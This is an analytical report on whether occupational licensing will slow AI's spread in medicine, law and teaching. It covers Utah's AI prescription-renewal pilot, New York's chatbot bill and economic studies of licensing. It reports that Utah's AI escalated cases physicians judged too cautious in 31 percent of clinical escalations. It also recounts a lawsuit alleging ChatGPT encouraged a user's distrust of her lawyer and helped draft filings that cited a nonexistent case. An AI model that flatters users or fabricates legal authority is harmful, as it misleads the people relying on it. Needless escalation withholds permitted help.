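# Occupational Licensing as a Brake on AI's Spread Through the Economy

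## What the argument claims and who makes it

An AI system built by the New York start-up Doctronic can renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, Axios reported in *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The law ordinarily requires a licensed human prescriber to do this, so the company needed special permission from Utah's regulators to use the system there.

An occupational licence is the government permission a person legally needs to do certain work for pay. American states issue most of these licences, each under its own laws, for occupations that range from surgery to hair braiding. Each licence has a scope of practice, the list of acts its holder may perform. A dental hygienist, for example, may clean teeth but not pull them. Anyone who does reserved work without the licence commits unauthorized practice, an offence under state law. Certification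 is less strict because it protects a title but lets people without the certificate do the work, so a garage may employ uncertified mechanics.

Many economists and commentators expect occupational licensing laws to slow the diffusion of AI, meaning its spread into use across firms, sectors and households. They argue that even if a model can draft a will or diagnose an infection, it may change little because only a licensed lawyer or physician can legally do the job. They also expect slower growth across the whole economy if medicine, law and education continue to need as many people as they do now.

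The share of American workers who need a licence has risen from about 5 percent in the 1950s to nearly a quarter now, according to Tabarrok's *'The Licensing Racket' Review* (2025). The Economic Innovation Group's *The Licensing Racket* (2025) gives a lower current figure of nearly 30 million people, or roughly one worker in five, which is more than twice the number of union members. These figures do not measure how much work AI would take over if the law allowed it, and they count a barber the same as a surgeon. The United States licenses a larger share of its workers than Britain, France or Sweden and a smaller share than Germany or Japan, according to figures that the Conversable Economist (2026) reports with some caution about the underlying surveys.

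### The five claims

The argument that licensing will hold back AI, and growth with it, needs all of the following to be true.

1. The law reserves certain tasks to people who hold a licence.
2. AI could do those tasks.
3. The law binds in practice, so that people who would otherwise turn to AI for the work go to a licensed person or go without.
4. Incumbents, the people who already hold licences, keep the law in place.
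5. The protected sector, the part of the economy where licensing law keeps AI from doing the work without a licensed person, is large enough, and its services hard enough to replace, to slow everything else.

Each of these claims can be false even if the others are true. A statute may forbid unlicensed legal advice while millions of people ask chatbots about their leases. A licensing rule may be very effective in an occupation that AI could not enter for other reasons, or in one too small to matter to national output.

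Those who expect slow growth mostly grant that AI is capable enough. OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, had already passed the medical licensing exam. Marginal Revolution's *GPT-4 Does the Medical Rounds* reported that Isaac Kohane, a Harvard physician who had worked with the model for about six months, found it did better than many doctors he had observed. Passing the exam gave the model no right to practise, and the argument is about this gap between what AI can do and what it is allowed to do.

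### Why a slow part can hold back the whole

Much of the discussion of AI and growth starts from *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a blog post by Tyler Cowen (2025), an economist at George Mason University. Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual economic growth by half a percentage point. He is optimistic about the models but gives three main mechanisms outside them that he thinks will slow their effect on growth.

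One part of the argument is cost disease, an idea from the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. A string quartet needs the same four players and the same half hour as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes many times more goods. The players' pay must still rise roughly in step with pay elsewhere, or they would leave for other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to goods. As long as people keep buying concerts, the sectors that improve slowly take a growing share of spending, and average growth falls towards theirs. The more efficient AI makes other sectors, the more the slow ones hold down average growth. Cowen thinks that such sectors already make up a big part of the American economy, that many of them are run or subsidised by government, and that they will be slow to use AI well.

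Cowen's next mechanism is the bottleneck, an input or step that does not improve and so limits the output of everything that depends on it. If AI generated good ideas for drugs ten times as fast, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still approved drugs at its old pace, patients would get new drugs only at that pace. Cowen adds that bottlenecks can also come from outside regulation, such as energy shortages or employees who hate AI.

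He then takes the point to its extreme with the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In some kinds of work, the weakest worker determines the output of the whole team, however good the others are. Cowen's example is basketball, where opponents can keep attacking through the worst defender. Once AI is the strongest member of such a team, the humans limit what the team can produce, and most of the extra intelligence in a better model is wasted.

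Cowen does not calculate his half-point estimate from these mechanisms. He calls it "very much a guess" and seems to rely at least as much on history: electricity took up to forty years to spread, and growth in North America has stayed close to 2 percent a year for reasons he admits he cannot model. He still expects AI to spread faster than electricity did.

Cowen's post does not mention licensing. He names the FDA, which approves products and does not license workers, and the university faculty senate, whose members need no state licence to teach. The licensing thesis is therefore a narrower version of his view, with one cause in place of his many. It also adds a legal barrier that the O-ring argument lacks. Cowen makes an exception for work in which the machine does not need to collaborate with humans, and a firm held back by its weakest workers has a strong incentive to move as much of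 its work as it can into that category. A law that requires a licensed person at each step forbids this.

His later statements keep the same estimate and still don't mention licensing. Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* quotes what he told the magazine in July 2025: the stronger AI gets, the more the other factors become bottlenecks, and the bottleneck could be energy, human stupidity, regulation, data or institutional sluggishness. TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), an interview summary, reports that in January 2026 he still forecast half a point, allowed that a full point was possible, and described about half of the economy as "perpetually sluggish". That half includes government, nonprofits, higher education and much of health care, so its boundaries are quite different from those of the licensed occupations. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as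 fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) reproduces a description of a keynote he gave in May 2026. According to that description, human bottlenecks will limit AI to raising growth from about 2 to about 2.5 percent, and elite professionals are among those who lose from AI. The second claim fits a little awkwardly with the idea that their licences will protect them, though a profession can lose status and keep its legal monopoly.

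Cowen is also less attached to cost disease than the post suggests. He debated it with his colleague Alex Tabarrok on their podcast in October 2025. According to the episode description for The Marginal Revolution Podcast's *The Baumol Effect* (2025), he objects that people invoke the effect after the fact and that it cannot make predictions. If so, it is weak support for a forecast about AI. Tabarrok, by contrast, concluded in a book with Eric Helland that Baumol's account of rising prices in education and health care is almost entirely correct, according to Econlib. This complicates the case for blaming licensing for those prices, since cost disease can raise prices without licensing laws, as it does for string quartets. Coey (2025) raises a different objection, pointing out that cost disease can hold down aggregate growth while AI transforms broad sectors and living standards rise a great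 deal.

Two years before Cowen's post, the economist Eli Dourado reached an even gloomier view in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, which examines what holds back four sectors big enough to move national productivity. He argues that land-use policy holds back housing, while permits, lawsuits and public opposition hold back energy. Transport suffers from rules such as the ban on supersonic flight over land and from the federal government's resistance to smaller train crews. In health care, he sees the worst problem as the cost of clinical trials, which had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient. Computers and the internet removed none of these obstacles, and Dourado saw no reason why AI would. He did expect AI to upend media, where anyone may publish, but media is only about 2 percent of world output.

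Almost nothing on that list is a licensing law. The closest is Dourado's remark about estate agents, who in 2023 still took nearly 6 percent of the price of most American homes. He had once expected the internet to break what he calls their cartel. It did not, and he doubts that machine learning will. Estate agents need state licences, but he does not say that licensing protects their commissions. One failed forecast about the internet is also weak evidence about machine learning, which can do far more of an agent's work than a website could.

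### Where licensing comes in

The case against licensing itself comes from a separate literature, most of it older than the current worry about AI. Tabarrok, who also teaches at George Mason and writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, is one of licensing's firmest critics. He attributes much of its growth to professional groups that organise, lobby legislatures to shut out competitors, and seldom give up the protections they win. He would deregulate the professions as the United States deregulated airlines and trucking. He thinks alarm installers and interior decorators should need no licence, and where health is at stake he cites with approval the idea of narrower rules, as when the state inspects restaurant kitchens instead of licensing cooks.

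Tabarrok set this out in a review of *The Licensing Racket*, a book by Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University who spent hundreds of hours at meetings of licensing boards. Legislatures pass the licensing laws but leave enforcement to these boards, which members of the licensed profession usually dominate. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Licensing Racket* (2025), Allensworth found that Tennessee's board for alarm-system contractors was ten times more likely to act on a complaint about unlicensed work than on one about quality or safety. Most of the complaints about bad work came from consumers, and the board dismissed most of those. Tabarrok's post does not mention AI.

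Allensworth does make the connection in a Marketplace interview, *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025). She said that licensing makes professions slow to react to technology, and that boards do not see this happening because their members are experts in their trade, not in regulation. Her example comes from the same Tennessee board. A programmer had built facial recognition software and was selling it to schools and hospitals to keep out people such as known sex offenders. The board decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence. By his account, getting one would have taken months, and his business failed because competitors caught up in the meantime. This is a single case, told by the man who lost, but it shows how a board can apply an old scope of practice to a product that nobody had in mind when the law was written.

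Other writers have linked licensing to AI in individual professions. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, list the rules on unauthorized practice as one of three bottlenecks between capable AI and affordable legal help. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution in 2025, objected to state laws that treat licensed humans as the only possible providers of mental health care, and wondered which interest groups had driven them. The blog's most direct attack on licensing as a barrier to chatbots, *Claude on NY's Senate Bill S7263* (2026), consists mostly of answers by Anthropic's model Claude. The answers describe the bill, which concerns professional advice from chatbots, as a plain case of organised professions winning protection at the expense of a public that will never know what advice it missed.

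Pasquale and Vaheesan defend licensing in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)*, arguing that the campaign against it undermines important social objectives and distracts from worse problems in the labour market. Even Allensworth said on Freakonomics that medicine, nursing and law need something like a licensing board, though a much better one than they have. The traditional justification for licensing is that patients cannot judge a doctor's competence, but technology may be weakening this justification. Cato Unbound's *Asymmetric Information and Medical Licensure* (2015), a reply to an essay by Cowen and Tabarrok, noted that insurers had gathered enough data to price malpractice cover on each doctor's own record rather than on impersonal factors, as they once had.

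### Blocked or delayed

The claim that licensing will stop AI has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, licensing law blocks AI however capable it is, so a model twice as good would be no more useful to a patient than today's. In the weak form, licensing delays AI, but the law eventually permits it.

Dourado comes closest to the strong form. He writes that without political reform, stagnation will continue "no matter how good AI models get", but he is writing about land use, permits and clinical trials. He also admits that he could be wrong, recalling that as a teenager he watched a jerky clip over dial-up and decided that online video would never work.

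Allensworth holds the weak form of the argument. She expects boards to resist until they are forced to change, as the pandemic forced medical boards to accept telemedicine. She also thinks that much of what now counts as the practice of law will no longer count as it, so that AI can provide it. Ball predicts something similar for drug approval. He thinks a record backlog will build up, and regulators will then act to break it. Federal policy also shows signs of changing. The Washington Post reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration was preparing the ground for chatbots that diagnose and prescribe (excerpted in Pacifici 2026, *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*).

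The two forms differ in how the politics respond as AI improves. Better AI makes a ban more harmful to the public, which ought to weaken the ban, but it also gives licence holders, who are better organised than the public, more to lose. The weak form means little until someone specifies how long the delay would last. A two-year delay would barely affect the growth figures, while a forty-year delay, the upper end of Cowen's figure for electricity, would outlast most present careers.

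## How licensing law blocks or admits AI in medicine, law and teaching

How long licensing delays AI depends partly on what the law forbids. The law treats a chatbot that sends a prescription to a pharmacy very differently from one that explains a lease to a tenant, and it treats software that drafts a letter for a lawyer to sign differently from both. Prescribing is the hardest of the three to open to AI.

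### Acts only a licensee may perform

State and federal laws allow only licensed medical professionals to prescribe drugs, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Anyone can ask a chatbot about blood pressure pills, but a pharmacist may not dispense them without a valid prescription.

Utah made its exception for Doctronic through a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a state waives particular rules for a named firm for a limited time, under supervision. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces it agrees, which in this case meant the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Zach Boyd, the office's director, acknowledged in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* that doctors regard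 the boundaries between medical roles as "kind of sacred", but added that his department redraws such boundaries all the time.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's system itself to authorise a Utah pharmacist to renew a prescription, and the licensing division will not treat this as unlicensed practice. The division also relaxes several telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and give patients access to them. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

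Under a further waiver, a Doctronic physician may be the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handles without ever dealing with the patient, and the division will not pursue this as unprofessional conduct. Every renewal therefore still carries the name of a licensed human, but the state has reduced what that person must do as the prescriber.

The contract covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and dose changes. A patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

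The contract also planned to reduce physician review in three phases. In phase one, physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them. In phase two, they would check renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and in phase three, only 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state now requires 250 renewals for each group of drugs before that group can leave phase one, and the office must approve the move.

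News reports disagree on whether a doctor still approves each renewal. In July, Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, described Utah as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, which is what the contract would eventually allow. At about the same time, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that there were still "doctors in the loop". In the latest account, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) reported on 4 November that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request, so the pilot had not left phase one ten months after its launch.

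In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) still recommended suspending the system immediately, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting or a new drug may interact with the old one. It also warned that patients who keep refilling without assessment can stay on outdated treatment for years. The consumer group Public Citizen, which has no licences to protect, made much the same point in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), denying that renewal is low-risk administrative work.

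The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the board is only advisory. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs the board, said to ABC News that members had in effect been told they had no say. The AI office has since set up a working group with board members. The episode suggests that a licensing board has much less power over AI when another part of the state government sets the terms.

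But a state cannot waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the open questions of whether such software is a medical device that needs FDA review and whether federal law lets anyone but a licensed human prescribe. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell ABC News whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agency could reverse that position without any change in the law.

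In May, Utah published results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In 97 percent of them, either the first reviewer or a second one found the renewal appropriate. The system escalated the other 28 percent of cases to a physician, as TechTarget also reported, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of the clinical escalations.

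These figures are encouraging but weak evidence. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so a question it failed to ask might never show up as a disagreement. The state has begun an independent review. An earlier status note, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, though outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system. It also reported no robust evidence of benefit yet, because most of those measurements would come in later phases.

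Utah has gone further with Nolla Health, whose system, unlike Doctronic's, may diagnose mild acne and issue a first prescription for creams. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, conducts daily reviews of prescriptions already issued to the next 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

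Other states have tightened the law on psychotherapy. In August 2025, Illinois reserved therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for support tasks such as paperwork but not to make therapeutic decisions. Violators face fines of up to $10,000. Nevada passed restrictions the same year. California's governor vetoed SB 903, a 2026 bill on AI in mental health care, while Utah adopted disclosure and privacy rules that gave makers of mental health chatbots a legal route to market. Even the Illinois ban is easier to get around than the law on prescribing. The state can fine a company that sells a chatbot as a therapist, but people can still discuss a divorce with a general-purpose chatbot without needing anyone's signature.

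### Advice given straight to the public

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would try to close that gap by making chatbot operators liable. An operator could not let a chatbot give substantive advice, or take any action, that would be a crime of unauthorized practice if an unlicensed person did it. The bill covers medicine, law, psychology and several other licensed professions. A user harmed by a violation could sue the operator for damages, and the operator could not defend itself by showing that it had told the user the chatbot was a machine.

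Much therefore depends on what the law already lets unlicensed people do. New York's highest court held in 1967 that a book on how to avoid probate was not the practice of law, because its author addressed the public and advised no particular reader. A chatbot that only explains what probate is resembles that book. The individual advice that makes a chatbot useful, such as telling a woman what to change in her will, looks much more like a lawyer's work.

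Claude's attack on the bill, posted on Marginal Revolution, is a public-choice argument, which explains a law by the interests of those who lobby for it. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies the bill would expose to lawsuits. The argument could still be right, but the post gives no evidence about who lobbied for this bill.

The bill's sponsor, State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, replied that it targets impersonation by chatbots posing as licensed professionals. This is only partly convincing, because the bill relies on two New York offences, using a professional title without a licence and practising without one. A chatbot that never claimed to be a doctor could still fall under the second. A bill confined to impersonation would be much narrower and would avoid most of the objections to this one. The Senate's technology committee approved S7263 in early 2026, but the bill still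 had several steps to pass before enactment.

In March 2026, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, seeking a similar result under a statute that long predates chatbots. According to the complaint, a woman had settled a disability claim against the insurer and later doubted her lawyer's advice. She showed the lawyer's message to ChatGPT, which encouraged her doubts. She then dismissed the lawyer, tried to reopen the settled case, and filed dozens of papers that ChatGPT had helped her write, at least one of which cited a nonexistent case.

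Nippon Life wants about $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, of abusing the legal process, and of breaking the Illinois Attorney Act, which forbids anyone to practise law without a licence from the state's supreme court. OpenAI has said the complaint has no merit. For now, the suit matters mainly for its legal theory.

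The theory is unusual because the party suing is the insurer, the opponent of the woman who took the chatbot's advice. If courts accept it, an AI company could owe money to anyone who has to answer a lawsuit that its chatbot helped write. Courts may well hesitate, since the woman had every right to represent herself, and a library that lent her a book of legal forms would owe the insurer nothing. It is harder to say whether software that tells her what to file is still comparable to such a book.

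### AI used under a professional's signature

Most use of AI in medicine and law avoids these disputes because a licensed person takes responsibility for the result. The American Bar Association advised in a 2024 ethics opinion that lawyers may use generative AI if they understand its limits, keep client information confidential and check its output. The Illinois therapy law similarly allows AI for support tasks. Licensing leaves room for AI in this work but can limit how much it adds.

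The licensee's time limits how much work she can do with AI. Suppose a legal matter takes a lawyer ten hours without AI and three hours with it, including checking. She can then handle about 3.3 times as many matters. A better model raises this figure only if it cuts those three hours, for example by letting her safely check less. If the rules require her to read every page however reliable the model has become, her reading speed limits how many matters she can handle.

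The ceiling on how many patients each physician can cover might rise as Utah's rules loosen. In phase one, a physician reviews every case. If the system still escalated 28 percent of cases in phase three, and physicians sampled 5 to 10 percent of the rest, they would review about a third of all cases. The same number of physicians could then cover roughly three times as many patients, if each case took equally long. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told ABC News that he imagines doctors managing thousands more patients than they do today. That would require far fewer escalations as well as looser rules. He told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more cases. Doing so would save physicians' time but remove some of the caution the state relies on.

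### A licence for the AI itself

Physicians' time would no longer be a constraint if the AI, or the company that runs it, could hold its own licence. The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by the investor Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill that would allow this. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes the bill in detail. Under the September 2026 version, a state would license companies to provide clinical services through AI, including systems that diagnose and prescribe without a human checking each case.

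Under the bill, a company would first get a two-year provisional licence, then a full one when its system performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence on the basis of its sworn statement, whereas a regulator's delay usually keeps a newcomer out. The bill would also stop other licensing boards from restricting the use of these services, and any rule that materially narrowed what the services may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board chosen by the governor.

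Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions of the bill in 2026, and neither passed. The institute argues that oversight should protect public health rather than the incomes of existing professions. Azra Bihorac, the physician who writes Nonalgorithmic, replies that the bill instead protects the incomes of AI companies, for instance by capping some of the damages patients can win. She also objects that a state can question and discipline a doctor over a decision, but under the bill software would make the decision and the one physician involved would not be automatically liable.

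The American Medical Association (AMA), the main body representing American physicians, opposes licensing AI as a provider. Its October 2026 framework accepts that AI may take on clinical functions and uses the word "licensure", but a footnote defines this as permission to work in a defined clinical capacity, not a licence to practise medicine. The AMA wants AI to receive that authority based on evidence and keep it through demonstrated performance. It would divide liability by what each party controls, so developers would be liable for what they build, hospitals for how they deploy it, and physicians for the judgments they can meaningfully make.

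The AMA's members have an obvious interest in keeping AI below the rank of a doctor. The two sides disagree about titles, but both would make an AI's authority depend on how well it performs. They disagree more sharply about what should happen before there is evidence of that performance. The Cicero bill would let a company start work on its own sworn statement if the regulator was slow, while the AMA would have it wait.

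In Congress, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Healthy Technology Act in January 2025, after trying earlier versions. The bill would change federal drug law so that an AI system could count as a practitioner entitled to prescribe, provided that the state concerned had authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. This would settle the federal question that Gerke raised about Utah. States would not have to authorise AI prescribing, and only humans could prescribe in those that did not.

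Getting permission state by state is slow. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law across 22 states by the end of July, according to Manatt Health figures reported by Tanner. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, warned that companies facing 50 sets of rules may decide that the smaller states are "not worth it". Companies might then not sell an AI in a small state even if it is legal there.

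### Teaching

Teacher licensing restricts much less work than medical licensing does. States generally require public school teachers to hold a licence, with exceptions for shortages and, in many states, for charter schools. Most let private schools hire unlicensed teachers. Paid tutors need no licence anywhere in the country, and most states don't require one for parents who teach their children at home. A company can therefore sell an AI tutor to families without a teaching licence.

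The best-known barriers to AI in schools are district policies on what students may use, not licensing laws. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI in September 2026, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students. These policies would stand even if the states abolished teacher licences, and the districts could drop them without asking a legislature. Licensing does protect the teacher's job, because a public school that put an AI in charge of a class would still need a licensed adult to hold the post.

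### Where the law binds

Licensing law blocks AI most effectively where someone other than the patient or client has to enforce it. A pharmacist turns away a patient who has no valid prescription, and a school district's hiring office rejects an unlicensed applicant. Utah's experience suggests that such a block is strong but not permanent. Officials lifted it by contract and refused to restore it when the medical board protested, but in November 2026 a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request.

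Advice has no such gatekeeper. A tenant can ask a chatbot about her lease without anyone's cooperation, so the law on unauthorized practice hardly affects what she can find out, whatever it forbids. S7263 and the Nippon Life suit would change this by making the AI company the gatekeeper. A company liable for bad advice might stop giving advice at all, and a single change to its model could cut off help to millions of people at once. Licensing boards have never been able to do that, because they pursue offenders one at a time.

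## What research on licensing shows about supply, safety and new competitors

Licensing laws can hold back AI for long only if they survive, and the argument assumes that incumbents will keep them in place. Economists have two main explanations of why states license occupations. The public-interest explanation is that legislators want to protect customers, who cannot judge the work and can be hurt if it is bad. The incumbent explanation is that people already in the occupation want fewer competitors and persuade legislators to keep newcomers out.

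### Why licences arise and stay

Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, tested both explanations on laws covering more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. They scored each occupation on how serious a worker's mistakes could be, how complex the work was, and how closely the worker dealt with the public. They based the scores on descriptions of job tasks, including those in government handbooks from 1939 and 1977, so that they could judge older laws by the work as it was at the time.

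States regulated riskier work more often and generally earlier, as the public-interest explanation predicts. A state was 7 percentage points more likely to regulate an occupation by 2020 if it scored one standard deviation higher on the seriousness of mistakes. But licensing also spread to less risky work. Every state licenses barbers, whose work scores below average on both risk and complexity.

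Carollo and colleagues tested the incumbent explanation using the mass immigration of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Because immigrants might have chosen states for reasons that also affected licensing, the economists predicted arrivals based on where earlier immigrants from the same country had settled and which jobs they had taken in other states. One additional predicted immigrant per native-born worker over five years raised the likelihood of regulation by about 11 percent. Many of the early statutes required citizenship or English.

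They also collected the founding dates of state professional associations in nine occupations, including medicine, law and nursing. Within five years of an association's founding, the state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the occupation, with no sign of a rise beforehand. Civil engineering was an exception, probably because its national society at first opposed licensing.

Both explanations can be true of the same law. An association gains from a licence that improves the service, because customers will pay more for it, and also from one that only keeps rivals out. We therefore cannot infer from doctors' lobbying for a rule whether the rule protects patients.

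States rarely repeal licensing laws. They permanently repealed fewer than 5 percent of the policies in the database, and legislators directly chose only a fraction of those repeals. Some repeals came after the occupation had almost disappeared, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. More than half of the weaker laws, which only protected a title or made workers register, later became licensing laws.

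AI resembles a wave of immigration in that it brings cheap new competition. If professionals respond as native-born workers did, they will press for tighter rules, and both New York's chatbot bill and the AMA's opposition to licensing AI would fit that pattern. But this is only a cautious inference, because Carollo and colleagues did not study AI. They studied how occupations first became regulated, whereas doctors and lawyers already have licences and would be defending their scope of practice. New immigrants also had little political influence, while AI companies have a great deal of money to spend on lobbying. And the professions may matter less than they did. Since 1980, party control of a state's government has become a better predictor of new licensing laws, while the size of the occupation has become a worse one.

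Ride-hailing is a more recent precedent, and licence holders in Texas lost. Houston required Uber drivers to pass a fingerprint check and obtain a licence until May 2017, when the state legislature overrode the city's rules. Utah officials later did something similar to their state's medical board. Legislators almost never repeal licensing laws, but these laws can still lose their force when a higher authority overrides them or another agency waives them.

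A licence protects its holder's job. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?* compares unemployment among licensed and unlicensed workers before and after two recessions, using differences between state laws. Licensing reduced the rise in unemployment by 0.82 percentage points in the COVID-19 recession and by 1.11 points in the Great Recession. The proposed reason is that laid-off licensed workers can take unlicensed jobs, such as waiting tables, while the law keeps unlicensed workers out of licensed jobs such as nursing.

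The law treats AI in much the same way, since a lawyer may use a chatbot but a law firm may not replace all its lawyers with one. Licences could still protect workers less from AI than they do in a recession. If AI lets each lawyer handle three times as many cases, a firm may need fewer lawyers, and a licence does not oblige anyone to employ its holder.

### What licensing costs

Kleiner and Soltas (2019), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, measured the costs of licensing by using differences in which occupations states license. Texas, for instance, licenses opticians and Louisiana does not. From a national survey of about 625,000 workers between 2015 and 2018, they calculated the share of each occupation that held a licence in each state. They then compared each occupation with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state,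 so that a state's general wealth or an occupation's generally high pay would not distort the result.

They estimate that moving an occupation from wholly unlicensed to wholly licensed raises hourly wages by 15 percent and hours per worker by 3 percent, and cuts employment by 29 percent. The employment figure is the least certain. When they compared only similar occupations within each state, it shrank to about 8 percent, which they could not distinguish from zero. Their other main checks gave figures between about 18 and 32 percent.

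Licensing can raise wages by keeping people out of an occupation, which makes workers scarcer, or by improving the work, which makes customers willing to pay more. Higher wages alone therefore do not show that licensing restricts supply.

Kleiner and Soltas separate these effects with a model that treats a licence as a compulsory period of training. If higher pay does not make up for the training, fewer people enter the occupation, so the change in employment shows whether workers gain or lose. The change in total spending shows whether customers gain or lose. Suppose customers spent $100 million a year on opticians before licensing and $90 million after it, at higher prices. The model implies that the improvement was worth less to them than the increase in price. Spending of $110 million would imply that it was worth more.

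By this method, customers' higher willingness to pay offsets about 80 percent of the price increase, and higher wages cover only about 60 percent of the cost of workers' training. Licensing reduces the occupation's surplus, the total benefit that workers and customers get from trading the service, by about 12 percent, and workers bear about 70 percent of that loss.

Workers lobby for licensing laws even though these laws make workers as a group worse off, because states often exempt people already in the occupation from new requirements. Existing workers then get the higher wages, and only newcomers have to pay for the training.

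These figures do not apply to medicine or law, as Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge, because every state licenses physicians and lawyers, which leaves no unlicensed state for comparison. The model also leaves out harm to third parties, such as people walking past a badly built wall, and assumes that customers know what good work is worth. The journal version of *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2023) adds that licensing looks more favourable in occupations where it is more common. This is some reason to expect a better result for medicine than for opticians, though the study did not measure the effect for medicine.

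For AI, the estimates of the loss from licensing could instead be too low. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing delays young workers' entry into an occupation by about 1.1 years. An AI system generally cannot qualify for a licence under the law, however much training it has. Excluding a competent AI could therefore cause a larger loss than making an optician train for longer.

Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence. In *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, Hartley and Kleiner (2026) combined surveys from 44 countries and found that Denmark licenses the smallest share of its workers, about 14 percent, while India and South Africa each license more than 40 percent. Licensed workers earn 6 to 19 percent more than similar unlicensed ones. Countries with more licensing tend to have lower income per person.

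That last finding does not prove that licensing makes countries poor. Hartley and Kleiner point out that a poor country may adopt licences to raise quality or to bring informal work under regulation. Weak institutions could also cause both licensing and poverty. The surveys relied on workers' own answers and focused on the formal sector, a serious limitation in countries where much work is informal.

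In Marginal Revolution's *Occupational Licensing Around the World* (2026), Tabarrok doubts the Indian figure for a related reason. So many Indians work without the licence their job requires that they may answer the survey question differently from Germans. He still reads the comparison as evidence against licensing. Denmark and Sweden have capable governments and license relatively few workers, so he thinks we can rule out safety and quality as the reason licensing exists. That conclusion goes too far. Germany also has a capable government, and about a third of its workers need a licence, according to the OECD background note *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024). Denmark may protect its customers by other means.

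### Whether the public gets better service

Uber offers an unusually good test of whether licensed people do better work. Its software usually sends the nearest driver, so where licensed and unlicensed drivers work the same streets, which kind a passenger gets is close to random. In *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026) used this to compare trips near the border between New Jersey and New York City, which requires a licence, and in Houston after Texas abolished the city's requirement. They compared passengers' ratings and sensor data on how the drivers drove.

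They found no consistent evidence that licensing improved either measure. In Houston, drivers who joined after deregulation were indistinguishable from previously licensed drivers on both measures, although the two groups differed markedly in age and experience.

Earlier work on the Houston data had more mixed results. *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*, Hicks's 2022 dissertation, found that licensed drivers received higher ratings but braked hard more often, according to a U.S. Department of Labor review. The department rated the causal evidence as low because licensed and unlicensed drivers differed too much in experience to adjust for.

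Star ratings and braking data are also limited measures of driver quality. In an early draft of the Uber study, Hall and colleagues reported that passengers gave five stars to nearly 86 percent of rated trips, which leaves little room for a better driver to stand out. Neither measure would show whether a fingerprint check had kept a dangerous person from driving. The draft also found that licensing reduced the number of drivers and raised base prices. Hall worked for Uber at the time, and the company had an interest in that result, though this does not make it wrong.

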